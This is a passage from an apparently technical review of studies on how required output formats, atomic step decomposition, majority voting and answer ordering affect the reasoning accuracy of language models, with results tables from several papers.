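Some of these losses may come from parsing errors rather than worse reasoning. With the schema, 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's responses had parsing errors, which could account for almost all of its 63-point drop. Llama 3 had parsing errors in 23% of responses and lost 26 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo is stronger evidence that the schema harms reasoning, because it lost 27 points with almost no parsing errors.

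In tests by Tam and colleagues, GPT-4o mini scored higher on all three reasoning tasks when OpenAI's software enforced a schema than when the prompt only asked for the format. On GSM8K, it scored 91.7% with enforcement and 87.2% with the request, though free text was still better at 94.6%. The higher scores with enforcement are an exception to the paper's conclusion that stricter constraints generally do more harm to reasoning.

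Fixed output formats often helped with classification. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases, it scored 42% in free text, 60% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 85% in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode reduces errors by narrowing the possible answers.

### Comparable prompts and GPT-4o

Will Kurt reran Tam and colleagues' experiments on the same datasets and found that structured output improved the results. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) say in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* that the two studies disagree because Tam and colleagues' prompts weren't comparable across formats. Yuan and colleagues therefore built all their prompts from one template that asked for reasoning and an answer. They tested GPT-4o on eight tasks, including maths, credit data, fault analysis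 and code, and found that JSON, XML and YAML had no causal effect on its answers in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, one for each combination of task and format, each counted at two significance thresholds. At the looser threshold (p < 0.1), three of the 24 showed an effect of format, and chance alone would produce two or three. In one of the three, YAML raised accuracy at joining the last letters of words from 94.0% to 97.7%.

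These results are good evidence against a large general loss of accuracy for GPT-4o, but they can't rule out losses on hard problems. GPT-4o scored 94% or more in free text on three of the eight tasks, which leaves little room for a format to matter. On the fault-analysis task, accuracy rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, but the difference wasn't significant.

Small models were more sensitive, with an effect of format in 7 of 24 scenarios, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was consistently unaffected.

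### The format tax

Lee and colleagues define the format tax as the performance lost when a format is required:

format tax = performance in free form − performance in the required format

The measurements covered ten models and four formats: JSON, XML, LaTeX (a typesetting language) and Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists). The reasoning tests were competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The main comparison had reasoning traces turned off.

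Six of the models were open-weight, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Testing each with every format and task, with and without enforcement, gives 144 comparisons. The format made accuracy significantly worse in 72 of them and significantly better in 4. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results in total. Maths had the most significant declines, in 40 of 48 comparisons, while few of the differences on the science questions were significant.

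The table shows the six models' average accuracy in percent. In free form, it was 61.5%.

| Format | Requested in the prompt | Requested and enforced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JSON | 56.4 | 54.3 |
| XML | 57.4 | 54.5 |
| Markdown | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| LaTeX | 56.8 | 57.0 |
| All four | 57.3 | 55.7 |

Most of the loss therefore comes from the request. Lee and colleagues checked this by keeping the prompt the same and switching only the enforcement on or off. The request caused an average loss of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement added another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a significant loss, 36 showed it with the request alone. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%, but getting the format right didn't improve the answers.

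The measured loss from requiring a format depends partly on how answers are graded. In maths, the average loss was 10.1 points when a program extracted the final answers. It fell to 6.6, the figure Lee and colleagues report, when a language model judged whether the answers were equivalent, because the program had missed correct answers in unfamiliar markup.

They attribute much of the loss to changes in the length of the working. Of the formatted responses, 71% were shorter than the free response to the same question, and correct answers turned wrong most often when the length changed a lot in either direction. This evidence is only suggestive, because they sampled one response per question in each condition. About a quarter of the answers that were right in free form were wrong in the required format, which alone would lower accuracy by roughly 15 points. Average accuracy fell by only about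 four points, so answers that changed from wrong to right must have added back about 11. Much of the switching is probably due to chance.

Newer closed models did better: Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. But with enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy fell by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model for structured output mainly in JSON.

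A format can also improve reasoning if it makes the model work through the problem before answering. On the logic puzzles, the open model Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its free-form responses by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues. The JSON format made it reason in a separate field first, and its accuracy rose by about 8 points. Olmo 3.1 32B, another open model, made a quick guess on 16% of the puzzles when it answered in free form, and the required reasoning field prevented this.

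### A control in ordinary prose

Format instructions are often long, and the extra length or the extra work they demand could cause the loss by itself. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested this by comparing three prompts:

- Free reasoning: think step by step, then give the answer.
- Detailed prose: restate the problem, list the known values, describe the approach, show and check every step, and verify the result by another method, all in ordinary text.
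- JSON: the same analysis in a nested schema, with instructions of 1,774 characters.

The table shows average accuracy in percent over three runs on 100 competition problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

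Haiku lost 8 points when it had to give the more detailed analysis and another 28 when it had to put that analysis into JSON. On the much easier GSM8K problems, no format made a significant difference for any model. Fan concludes that a format reduces accuracy when the problem already takes up most of a model's capacity, but not when the model has capacity to spare. Haiku and Sonnet were about equally accurate with free reasoning, but on the problems both solved, Haiku used a median of 665 tokens and Sonnet only 94.

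The evidence that Sonnet is unaffected is weak. When Fan later retested Sonnet with the long schema, it scored 60% and 63%, although its results with free reasoning and shorter schemas hadn't changed. Fan attributes these scores to changes in how the provider was running the model, but those changes would have to have affected only the long schema.

This schema also prescribes a procedure, since its fields require the model to choose an approach, carry out numbered steps and check the result. Whether the procedure helps depends on the task. For multiple-choice questions, the schema also required an analysis of each option. Haiku gained 15 points on law questions but lost 13 on physics. Going through the options is a natural way to answer a law question, whereas physics problems usually need a derivation.

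### Why the results for Haiku 4.5 differ

Lee and colleagues found that asking for JSON slightly improved Haiku 4.5's maths score, while Fan found a loss of 36 points. Both results can be right, because the tests differed in three ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JSON schema | Reasoning and answer | Long nested schema |
| Problems | Competition maths, mixed difficulty | Competition maths, hardest level |
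| Output limit | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Accuracy with free reasoning | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy with JSON | 92.9% | 52.5% |

Fan's follow-up tests show that the output limit cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON responses, and that nearly all of those were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, JSON accuracy rose to 84.0%, less than 5 points below free reasoning and higher than the 80.7% for detailed prose in the main test. Most of the 28-point gap between prose and JSON therefore came from running out of tokens.

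Haiku lost no accuracy with a short schema for reasoning and answer, even on the hardest problems, which agrees with Lee and colleagues. It also lost no accuracy on GSM8K with the long schema. The collapse therefore required a long schema, problems that need a lot of working, and an output limit too low to fit both.

GPT-4o mini's results are better evidence that a complicated format can interfere with reasoning itself. The limit cut off none of its responses, and raising the limit increased accuracy only from 34% to 36%.

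Fan also argues that closed models seem immune to the format tax only because the tests are too easy for them. On 133 problems from AIME, a harder maths competition, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% with free reasoning and 91.0% with JSON. It solved 10 problems only with free reasoning and 3 only with JSON. If the format made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 9% of the time (p = 0.092). Opus also lost 4 points on graduate science questions, but that loss wasn't statistically significant either. Pooling the two tests gives p = 0.024, but Fan decided to pool them after seeing the results. A small loss in frontier models is plausible, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

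### Reasoning first and formatting later

If a required format hurts answers by displacing reasoning, letting the model finish reasoning before it formats the answer should help. Tam and colleagues found that most models stayed as accurate as they were in free text when they first answered in ordinary language and then converted the answer to the required format.

Lee and colleagues tested two versions of this on the open models. In one, the first call to the model produces a free-form answer and a second call puts it into the required format. In 42 of 72 comparisons, this was significantly more accurate than writing directly in the format, and in 2 it was significantly less accurate. In the other version, the model writes a reasoning trace before the formatted answer. That helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11, mostly on the logic puzzles. Two calls are safer, but they take longer and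 use about twice as many tokens.

The second call seems to change more than the format. With it, Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher on the science questions than it did in free form. The second call may have corrected some answers, or supplied an answer where the first response ended without one.

A reasoning trace probably helps because the model mostly ignores the format while writing it. At most 3% of the sentences in the traces mentioned anything related to the format. No model that Kwon and colleagues tested wrote its trace in JSON when told to. They counted this as a failure, but keeping the format out of the trace seems to protect the answer.

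Writing in LaTeX made the models' prose worse, even when a judge saw the text without its markup. Using two calls recovered part of the lost quality, but a reasoning trace didn't help and sometimes increased the loss. A model can work out the answer to a maths problem in the trace, but in a writing task it still has to compose the whole text in the required format.

Fan tried a single-call version, in which the model reasons freely and then writes JSON in the same response. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54% to 82%, and GPT-4o mini's from 37% to 57%. This prompt also used a much simpler schema, which may explain some of the gain. Haiku scored 90% when it wrote directly in the simpler schema, so simplifying the schema may have mattered more than delaying the JSON. Lee and colleagues kept the final format the same, so their two-call results are better evidence for delay.

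A format that leaves out the reasoning can be much worse. When Fan asked for JSON containing only the answer, GPT-4o fell from 56% to 17%. Haiku still scored 90%, probably because it wrote out its reasoning despite the instruction.

OpenAI and Anthropic give different advice on how to impose a schema. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends taking schema definitions out of the prompt where possible and using its Structured Outputs feature, which enforces them. Anthropic suggests asking for the structure in the prompt first, because newer Claude models can reliably match complex schemas. It also offers enforcement, which doesn't affect the model's performance according to its Japanese announcement of the feature, *Claude Developer Platform の構造化出力* (2025). Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with this for Haiku 4.5, whose average accuracy was 1.6 points higher with enforced JSON than in free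 form.

OpenAI's advice may not carry over to other models. When Lee and colleagues enforced a format without mentioning it in the prompt, the output was incoherent. Yuan and colleagues point out that OpenAI has trained its models to understand schemas. This may be why developers who use those models can leave schemas out of the prompt.

Some current models already reason before formatting by default. Anthropic doesn't let developers turn thinking off for Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, although the models can skip it on easy queries. Lee and Fan found the largest losses in models that answered without a reasoning trace, so those losses are probably a poor guide to how these models perform on hard problems. Formats still need testing, because Anthropic lists JSON output on reasoning tasks among the ways Claude Sonnet 5.5 differs from Sonnet 5, and a prompt that worked with one may not work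 with the other.

### How much of this applies to lists

None of these studies measured how well a model reasons when it must output only a numbered list. Of the four formats in *The Format Tax*, Markdown is the closest to a list. Asking for Markdown lowered scores by 2.9 points on average, the smallest drop of the four. But that prompt required only two headings, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, and the model could write anything under each. A list-only rule also restricts how the model writes its reasoning, so it could lower scores more.

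One of Fan's shorter schemas is closer to a list of steps. It requires an approach, numbered steps with a calculation and result for each, and an answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on the hardest maths problems.

| Model | Free reasoning | One reasoning field | Numbered steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 58.7 | 54.3 |
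| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 58.3 | 47.1 |

Only GPT-4o mini clearly did worse with numbered steps. A plain numbered list would presumably hurt performance no more than this, because it needs no brackets or field names. Models also often write such a list without being told to. The sample free-text answer in *Let Me Speak Freely?* works out a week's wages in six numbered steps. Requiring a list may hardly restrict the model if the list can contain the calculations and their results.

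Direct tests of lists mostly measure whether models follow the format. In *StructTest* (2024), models had to summarise texts as lists. Numbered points were easier than bullet points, probably because the numbers helped models stop at the required count. A limit on the length of each point made the task much harder, cutting many open models' scores to about a quarter. Indented points were hardest, and half the models scored almost zero on them. Planner prompts usually ask for an unindented numbered list, which is the easiest of these forms.

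Thinking can make a model less likely to follow a list format. *ListQA* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 on factual questions that call for a flat list or a list with sub-points. The models usually produced the right kind of list. With thinking turned on, they did so less often, but their answers were more factually accurate. The paper suggests that thinking leads to longer answers that depart from the requested structure.

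Requiring a fixed format may also reduce variety, which matters when the list is supposed to offer different ideas. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked 44 models for one-word answers to open requests such as "Name a tree". The models gave slightly more predictable answers in a data format such as JSON than in prose. The average surprisal, a measure of how unusual an answer is, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, roughly the difference between an answer given 29% of the time and one given 33% of the time. Only six models showed a significant change individually, so "collapses" is a strong word for the effect. Whether longer lists of ideas also become less varied remains untested.

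### What a bare list leaves out

A list of worked steps can contain the whole solution, but a list that serves as a plan often contains only instructions. For the pens problem, the plan might be:

1. Multiply 12 by 8.
2. Divide by 3.
3. Multiply by £2.

Only the order of the list suggests that step 2 uses the result of step 1. The list also omits the reason for dividing by 3, which matters when the numbers change. If one box is two pens short, there are 94 pens, and following the plan gives 31⅓ lots and takings of £62.67. But the shop sells pens only in threes, so anyone who knew the reason for step 2 would round down to 31 lots, which sell for £62 and leave one pen over.

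A reasoning model's trace may cover this, but whoever carries out the plan might not see the trace. In LangChain's first planner, an explanation written before the list wouldn't reach the executor either.

Anthropic's prompting guide includes a sample instruction for reports and explanations to use lists only for "truly discrete items" and to avoid "fragmenting information into isolated points". Steps that depend on each other aren't discrete in this sense, but software may still need them as a list. In that case, a developer can ask for the reason within each item, as in "2. Divide by 3 and round down, because the shop sells pens only in threes." The software can split this list just as easily, and the executor gets the condition along with the step.

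## Requiring atomic steps

Planner prompts that ask for a list of steps often ask for small ones, like the "simple atomic steps" in GeniA's prompt. The usual reasoning is that models make fewer mistakes on small steps and that people and programs can check them more easily. Whether small steps improve the final answer depends on how small they are, what information the model gets for each one, and whether it does them all in one response.

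### What counts as one step

A step is atomic if it can't usefully be split further, which depends on what carries it out. A calculator can do 7,869 ÷ 43 in a single operation. A person with pencil and paper needs several, and a small model that has to answer without reasoning may get it wrong while getting 96 ÷ 3 right.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) informally define a step as small enough if the model is likely to produce the right answer and no particular wrong answer is more likely. A step can therefore be atomic for one model but not for another. For example, Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard moves in Checker Jumping differ between models.

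The number of verbs in an instruction is a poor measure of its size. In *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave trained agents instructions at several levels of detail for 20 household tasks in a simulated home. More action verbs went with higher success at some task lengths and lower success at others. The only consistent predictor was width, the largest number of facts the agent has to keep track of at once. "Clean shoe 1" has a width of 3, because the agent has to reach the shoe while holding a rag that is still wet. "Clean shoe 2" has a width of 4, because the first shoe also has to stay clean. However, the correlation between width and success was weak, at −0.26 for the shortest tasks.

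The agents did best with the finest and the coarsest instructions and worse in between. Huang and colleagues link the good results with coarse instructions to agents relying mostly on what they saw and little on the text, so these results are weak evidence for coarse plans. The agents had also trained on the instructions, unlike a model following a prompt.

### One response or separate calls

A rule in the prompt such as "each step must be atomic" changes how finely the model divides its writing. If the model carries out the steps in the same response, every step can still draw on the whole problem and all the earlier work. Software can instead send each step to the model in a separate call that contains only what that step needs. Most of the strong results for atomic steps come from separate calls, so they don't show that adding the word "atomic" to a prompt helps.

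Pushkin and Abbé compared three ways of having a model solve the same puzzles, always with the optimal strategy in the prompt. In the first, the model wrote the whole solution in one response. In the second, it went as far as it could and restarted from the position it had reached. In the third, it made one move per call. One move per call generally worked best. The exception was GPT-5.2, which did better with restarts on the larger Checker Jumping boards.

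Isolation may help because earlier work can distract a model. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, gave models several unrelated competition maths problems in one prompt and graded only the last. All five open-weight models (7 to 120 billion parameters) did worse on that problem than when it was the only one in the prompt, while the commercial models were less affected. Responses that ran out of tokens counted as wrong, which may explain part of the decline. The earlier problems were also irrelevant to the last, whereas the earlier steps of a plan usually contain results that later steps need.

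### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues took separate calls to an extreme with a Tower of Hanoi of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, makes each move in a new call. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy for choosing the next move:

- If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
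- Otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The model returns its move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call.

Each step makes one move but involves several operations. The model typically checks which disk moved last, finds the top disk on each peg, tests the possible moves and rewrites all three pegs. It got roughly 999 in 1,000 of these steps right, so splitting them further was unnecessary.

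To guard against errors at each step, MAKER discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and it samples more responses until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. With these safeguards, the system completed all the moves without error.

The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write a reasoning trace. Meyerson and colleagues chose it by measuring several models' error rates on a sample of moves and calculating what the full run would cost with each. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors but would have cost more. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheapest, but the service that hosted it was less reliable.

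The run still used a lot of computation for a puzzle that an ordinary program can solve in seconds. At three votes per move, it made more than 3.1 million calls. The shortest response in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, which suggests a total of at least 800 million output tokens.

Error rates per move barely changed as the number of disks grew. This fits the design, in which each call handles one position regardless of the task's length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to write out entire solutions, made its first error earlier on a larger puzzle than on a smaller one.

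People had supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so the result shows reliable execution, not planning. In a smaller experiment, gpt-4.1-mini also divided the problems itself. In some calls it proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, and in others it voted on the proposals and the solutions. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit by five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones.

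### What voting adds

By the pⁿ formula, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. If three independent calls answer each step and the majority wins, a step succeeds when all three calls are right or exactly two are:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

With a 0.9997 chance of success on each step, the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 0.9997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%, but the chance of completing a million steps is still practically zero.

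MAKER's rule is stricter, because it requires a lead of k votes. Let p be the probability that one vote is right, and assume that all wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image in which right and wrong votes change places. The mirror image has k more wrong votes than right ones, so it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. This gives

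P(the right answer wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of an error-free run with 20 disks:

| Required lead | 90% right per call | 99% right per call | 99.9% right per call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no real vote) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

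Small increases in the lead make a large difference, and the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, which is just over three for k = 3 and p = 0.999.

Meyerson and colleagues also calculate the effect of making m moves per call instead of one. Votes agree less often because a whole sequence has to match, and the cost rises by a factor of 1/pᵐ⁻¹. They stress that this growth is exponential, but at p = 0.999 it adds only 1% to the cost for ten moves per call and 10% for a hundred. At ten thousand moves per call, the cost is multiplied by about 22,000, which is prohibitive.

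The formula therefore gives little reason to prefer one move per call to ten. Larger steps would also save tokens, because the prompt wouldn't have to repeat the rules for every move. But the formula assumes that a model stays equally accurate as its response gets longer, which may not be true.

### When the votes share an error

Voting works only if the calls make different mistakes. The table gives the chance of completing 100 steps in three made-up cases. In the top two, a single call is right 99% of the time on average.

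| Errors | One call per step | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All independent | 37% | 97% | almost 100% |
| One in ten shared by every call | 37% | 88% | 90% |
| All on one step, which is right 40% of the time | 40% | 35% | 27% |

In the middle row, every call fails on one step in a thousand, so more votes cannot raise the result above 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%. The bottom row has the highest average accuracy per step, 99.4%, but voting lowers its result because the wrong answer usually wins the vote on some steps.

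A trial run can easily miss shared errors. When Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

Discarding suspect responses removed some of these cases. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The long responses were too rare to affect average accuracy much, but they and badly formatted responses accounted for some of the shared errors. Developers often use software to repair faulty formatting, but doing so in this experiment would have kept answers that were more likely to be wrong.

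Step 10,241 was the hardest and needed 18 votes. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and one peg's list began with disk 14 and ended in "4, 3, 2". In the wrong answers, the model took disk 14 to be the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. It sometimes added disk 13 at the start of the list and sometimes at the end. These counted as different answers, which split the wrong votes between them. Both also put a larger disk on a smaller one, so a program that checked the rules would have rejected them without a vote.

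### The hardest step sets the limit

The Tower of Hanoi was a favourable task for MAKER because it has no especially hard moves like those in Checker Jumping. With enough votes, a step is almost certain to succeed if the right answer is the most common one, and almost certain to fail if it isn't. Success on the whole puzzle therefore depends on the hardest step.

Isolated calls also can't recover from such an error. Each call receives only the current board, so if an earlier call left out a red piece, later calls continue without it. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. A model that writes several moves in one response still has the earlier boards in its context and can detect the inconsistency.

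How hard a step is can depend on where the model starts. On one Checker Jumping board, GPT-5.2 got move 63 right 50% of the time when it started there. It got move 63 right 74% of the time when it started one move earlier and predicted both moves, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. Asking for a step in isolation can therefore make it harder than it would be in a longer sequence.

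### Looking ahead before each move

Pushkin and Abbé's method, Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD), uses this effect. For each move, it works as follows:

1. Several isolated calls each predict the next move and board. If they all agree, the software accepts the answer.
2. If they disagree, the model predicts the next eight moves from the current board and also from the board before it.
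3. The software discards any prediction from the earlier board that contradicts the move it has already accepted.
4. The remaining predictions vote on the current move until one answer leads by three.

Move 63 shows why discarding predictions helps. Predicting from one move earlier, GPT-5.2 got moves 62 and 63 each right 74% of the time, so nearly every prediction with the correct move 62 also had the correct move 63. If the software has accepted the correct move 62, almost all the remaining predictions are right about move 63. Half the votes come from these predictions and half from the current board, where 50% are right, so about 75% of all votes are right. Requiring a lead of three votes then picks the right answer about 96% of the time, compared with about 50% using isolated votes alone.

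The table shows o4-mini's results on Checker Jumping. Token counts are averages per attempt, in millions.

| Pieces per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD | Tokens, in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% | 0.3, 1.0, 3.8 |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% | 0.4, 1.3, 5.6 |

With 13 pieces per side, LEAD still solved 76% of puzzles, but it solved none without the votes from the earlier board. When the model predicted only as far as the current move, success fell to 28%, so looking further ahead also mattered.

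LEAD improves the decision before the software accepts a move, but it doesn't undo mistakes. Once a wrong move is in the record, later predictions have to agree with it. LEAD also accepts a wrong move immediately if all the isolated calls make the same error. This happened so often on the largest boards that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial votes to 70 for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of the puzzles with 17 pieces per side, using 43.5 million tokens per attempt.

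A program that counted the pieces might have been a simpler remedy here. It would have caught the typical errors on Checker Jumping, which changed the number of pieces. MAKER's format check rejected any position in which a disk was missing or appeared twice, but the voting method that Pushkin and Abbé compared with LEAD had no such check. LEAD is more useful for tasks where nobody can write one.

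### Step size in ordinary tasks

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) tested step size on a task closer to office work. The model had to determine the value-added tax on invoices between European countries, which involves five subtasks: classifying the goods or services, finding the country whose rules apply, looking up the rate, checking for exemptions, and deciding whether the customer, rather than the supplier, has to account for the tax (the "reverse charge").

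Claude Haiku 4.5 handled all five subtasks in every setup, with the same tools and checks. The setups differed only in whether one worker did all five subtasks or the software divided them among two, three or five workers. A worker is one model role with its own prompt. Each setup ran five times on 40 invented cases. Each of the last three columns counts the runs in which the earliest mistake was in that column's subtask.

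| Workers | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Country | Rate | Reverse charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72% | 11,317 | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| 2 | 83% | 14,590 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| 3 | 83% | 13,591 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 5 | 77% | 15,845 | 6 | 1 | 39 |

Splitting the work reduced errors and changed where they occurred. The single worker often chose the wrong country, while with five workers most errors were in the reverse-charge decision, which depends on all the earlier results. The groupings between one and five workers had the fewest errors overall.

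However, the evidence that a middle size is best is weak. The six-point lead of two workers over five has a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 12.5 points. Even the 11-point lead of two workers over one isn't significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.17).

The split setups also used 20% to 40% more tokens than the single worker. To test whether the extra tokens explained their lead, Santos gave a single agent without the controlling software a longer prompt, so that it used about as many tokens as the two-worker setup. The agent scored 76.5%, and the difference from two workers could be due to chance. The best grouping may also depend on the type of case. One worker did best on domestic sales, with 96%, and three did best on sales between businesses in different countries, with 92%, but there were only ten cases of each type.

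For questions that require several facts, one extra step seems to help. Bian, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Query to Logic*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo split these questions into sub-questions and answer them in order. They compared the number of sub-questions with the number of facts in the dataset's solution. The F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

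| Sub-questions compared with the dataset | Share of questions | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One too few | 12.4% | 0.408 |
| Same number | 46.4% | 0.479 |
| One extra | 39.2% | 0.686 |

Bian and colleagues conclude that a redundant step does much less harm than a missing one and often helps. But the model determined the number of sub-questions, so the groups being compared contain different questions, and the extra step may not be redundant. In one of their examples, the question is which of two films had the director who died first. The dataset lists four facts, the two directors and their dates of death, but answering the question requires another step to compare the dates.

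A correct split of such a comparison question therefore counts as having one step too many. Comparison questions may also be easier, since the answer is often one of two names in the question. Questions that simply chain facts together scored 0.476, almost the same as the group with the same number of steps. The table may therefore mostly reflect question type. Settling this would require splitting the same questions in different ways.

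Grading seems well suited to small questions because an evaluator can often check each requirement separately. In *OmniVerifier-C1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether an image matches its description. The model splits the description into yes-or-no questions and scores the image by the share it satisfies. When they used this score as the reward for training the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the generator reached 0.77 on a test of whether images match their prompts, compared with 0.68 when the grader gave only a single true-or-false verdict.

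The two graders in that comparison differ in how they assign scores as well as in how they judge images. An image that meets nine of ten requirements gets 0.9 from the grader that splits descriptions and 0 from the other, so the generator may have learned more from the partial credit than from better judgments. In a separate test of the graders, the one that splits descriptions was only slightly more accurate, at 68.4% against 67.2%.

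### What separate steps lose

A separate call receives only the information the software passes to it, so somebody has to work out in advance what each call needs. An early version of Santos's software didn't give the reverse-charge worker the invoice amounts it needed to calculate the tax. The worker could do the calculation only if an earlier worker happened to include the amounts in its output. Santos found the mistake and repeated the experiment. A single worker with the whole invoice would have had the amounts.

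The wording of an earlier answer can also break a later question. In an example from Bian and colleagues, an older planning method was used to find where the father of Marianus V of Arborea was born. The first question was who Marianus was, and the answer was "Marianus V was the Judge of Arborea". The software inserted that whole sentence into the next question, which then asked for the birthplace of the father of "Marianus V was the Judge of Arborea". A model working in one response would probably have used only the name.

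False results spread easily between workers as well. In each case, Santos replaced one intermediate result with a wrong one that had the correct format and would pass the automatic checks. Accuracy fell by 31.5 percentage points with one worker and by 46 to 48.5 points with two or more. The software later replaced the false result in about 78% of cases, but the new result could be wrong too, and other workers might already have used the false one.

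Workers that each handle part of a task in isolation also can't reconsider the whole answer. In another test, Santos forced a worker to fail and start again. This raised the accuracy of a single worker doing the whole task from 72% to 88%, the highest in the study, but took almost three times the usual number of tokens. Restarting a worker with a smaller share of the task brought no clear gain. Santos attributes the improvement to generating several complete solutions and keeping one that passes the checks. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that some of the tokens used to split a task might be more useful for retrying the whole task.

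Meyerson and colleagues suggest that limiting what each call knows about the overall task could improve safety, because the call is easier to audit and has less opportunity to cause harm. They didn't test this. The same limit makes it harder for the model to notice that a step no longer makes sense.

A planner prompt can limit these losses with an instruction to keep in one step any operations that depend on the same information, such as dividing the 94 pens by 3 and rounding down.

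## Requiring a particular last step

Some planner prompts also require a particular last step. For the pens problem, this might be an answer step, such as "Given these steps, state how much money the pens bring in", which turns the earlier results into what the user asked for. A checking step, such as "Check the total", can correct the answer or make it wrong. A reporting step, such as "Summarise how you got the total", describes finished work and should not change the answer. LangChain's planner rule requires an answer step, while the standard workflow for coding agents ends with a check.

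### Why the answer should follow the reasoning

A model writes in order, so each token can depend only on the text before it. If q is the question, r the written reasoning and a the answer, a model that reasons first draws r from P(r | q) and then a from P(a | q, r). If it answers first, it draws a from P(a | q), and the reasoning it writes afterwards depends on that answer, even if the answer is wrong.

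In principle, both orders could produce the same answers. That would require

P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

where the sum covers every line of reasoning the model might have written. But a model that answers first has to arrive at P(a | q) without writing out any of that reasoning, which is difficult when the problem needs several steps.

The order of fields in a JSON answer matters for the same reason. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode did significantly worse than a plain request for JSON at joining the last letters of words. All of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode responses put the answer field before the reason field. The model answered first and explained afterwards because JSON mode doesn't guarantee the order of the fields.

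GPT-4o mini scored 76% on this task in JSON mode and 86% when OpenAI's software enforced a schema. A fixed field order may explain part of that gap, though the two settings differ in other ways. Wei and colleagues better isolated the effect of position by putting the reasoning after the answer, and found that the benefit of reasoning disappeared.

Putting the answer last doesn't ensure that the reasoning before it is complete. Fan's long JSON schema ended with the answer field. Fan examined 81 wrong responses that used this schema, all to problems the same model had solved in free text. Thirty left out part of the reasoning, and six gave an answer too early. The output limit probably cut some of the 30 short.

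The order of the visible text matters less for a reasoning model, because the trace comes first. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* includes a sample instruction to "lead with the outcome" in the final message, and OpenAI has a similar one for GPT-5.6. These instructions are safe if the model has already worked out the answer in its trace or with tools. With thinking turned off, the same instruction could make a model commit to an answer before working it out.

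### Submitting the answer through a function call

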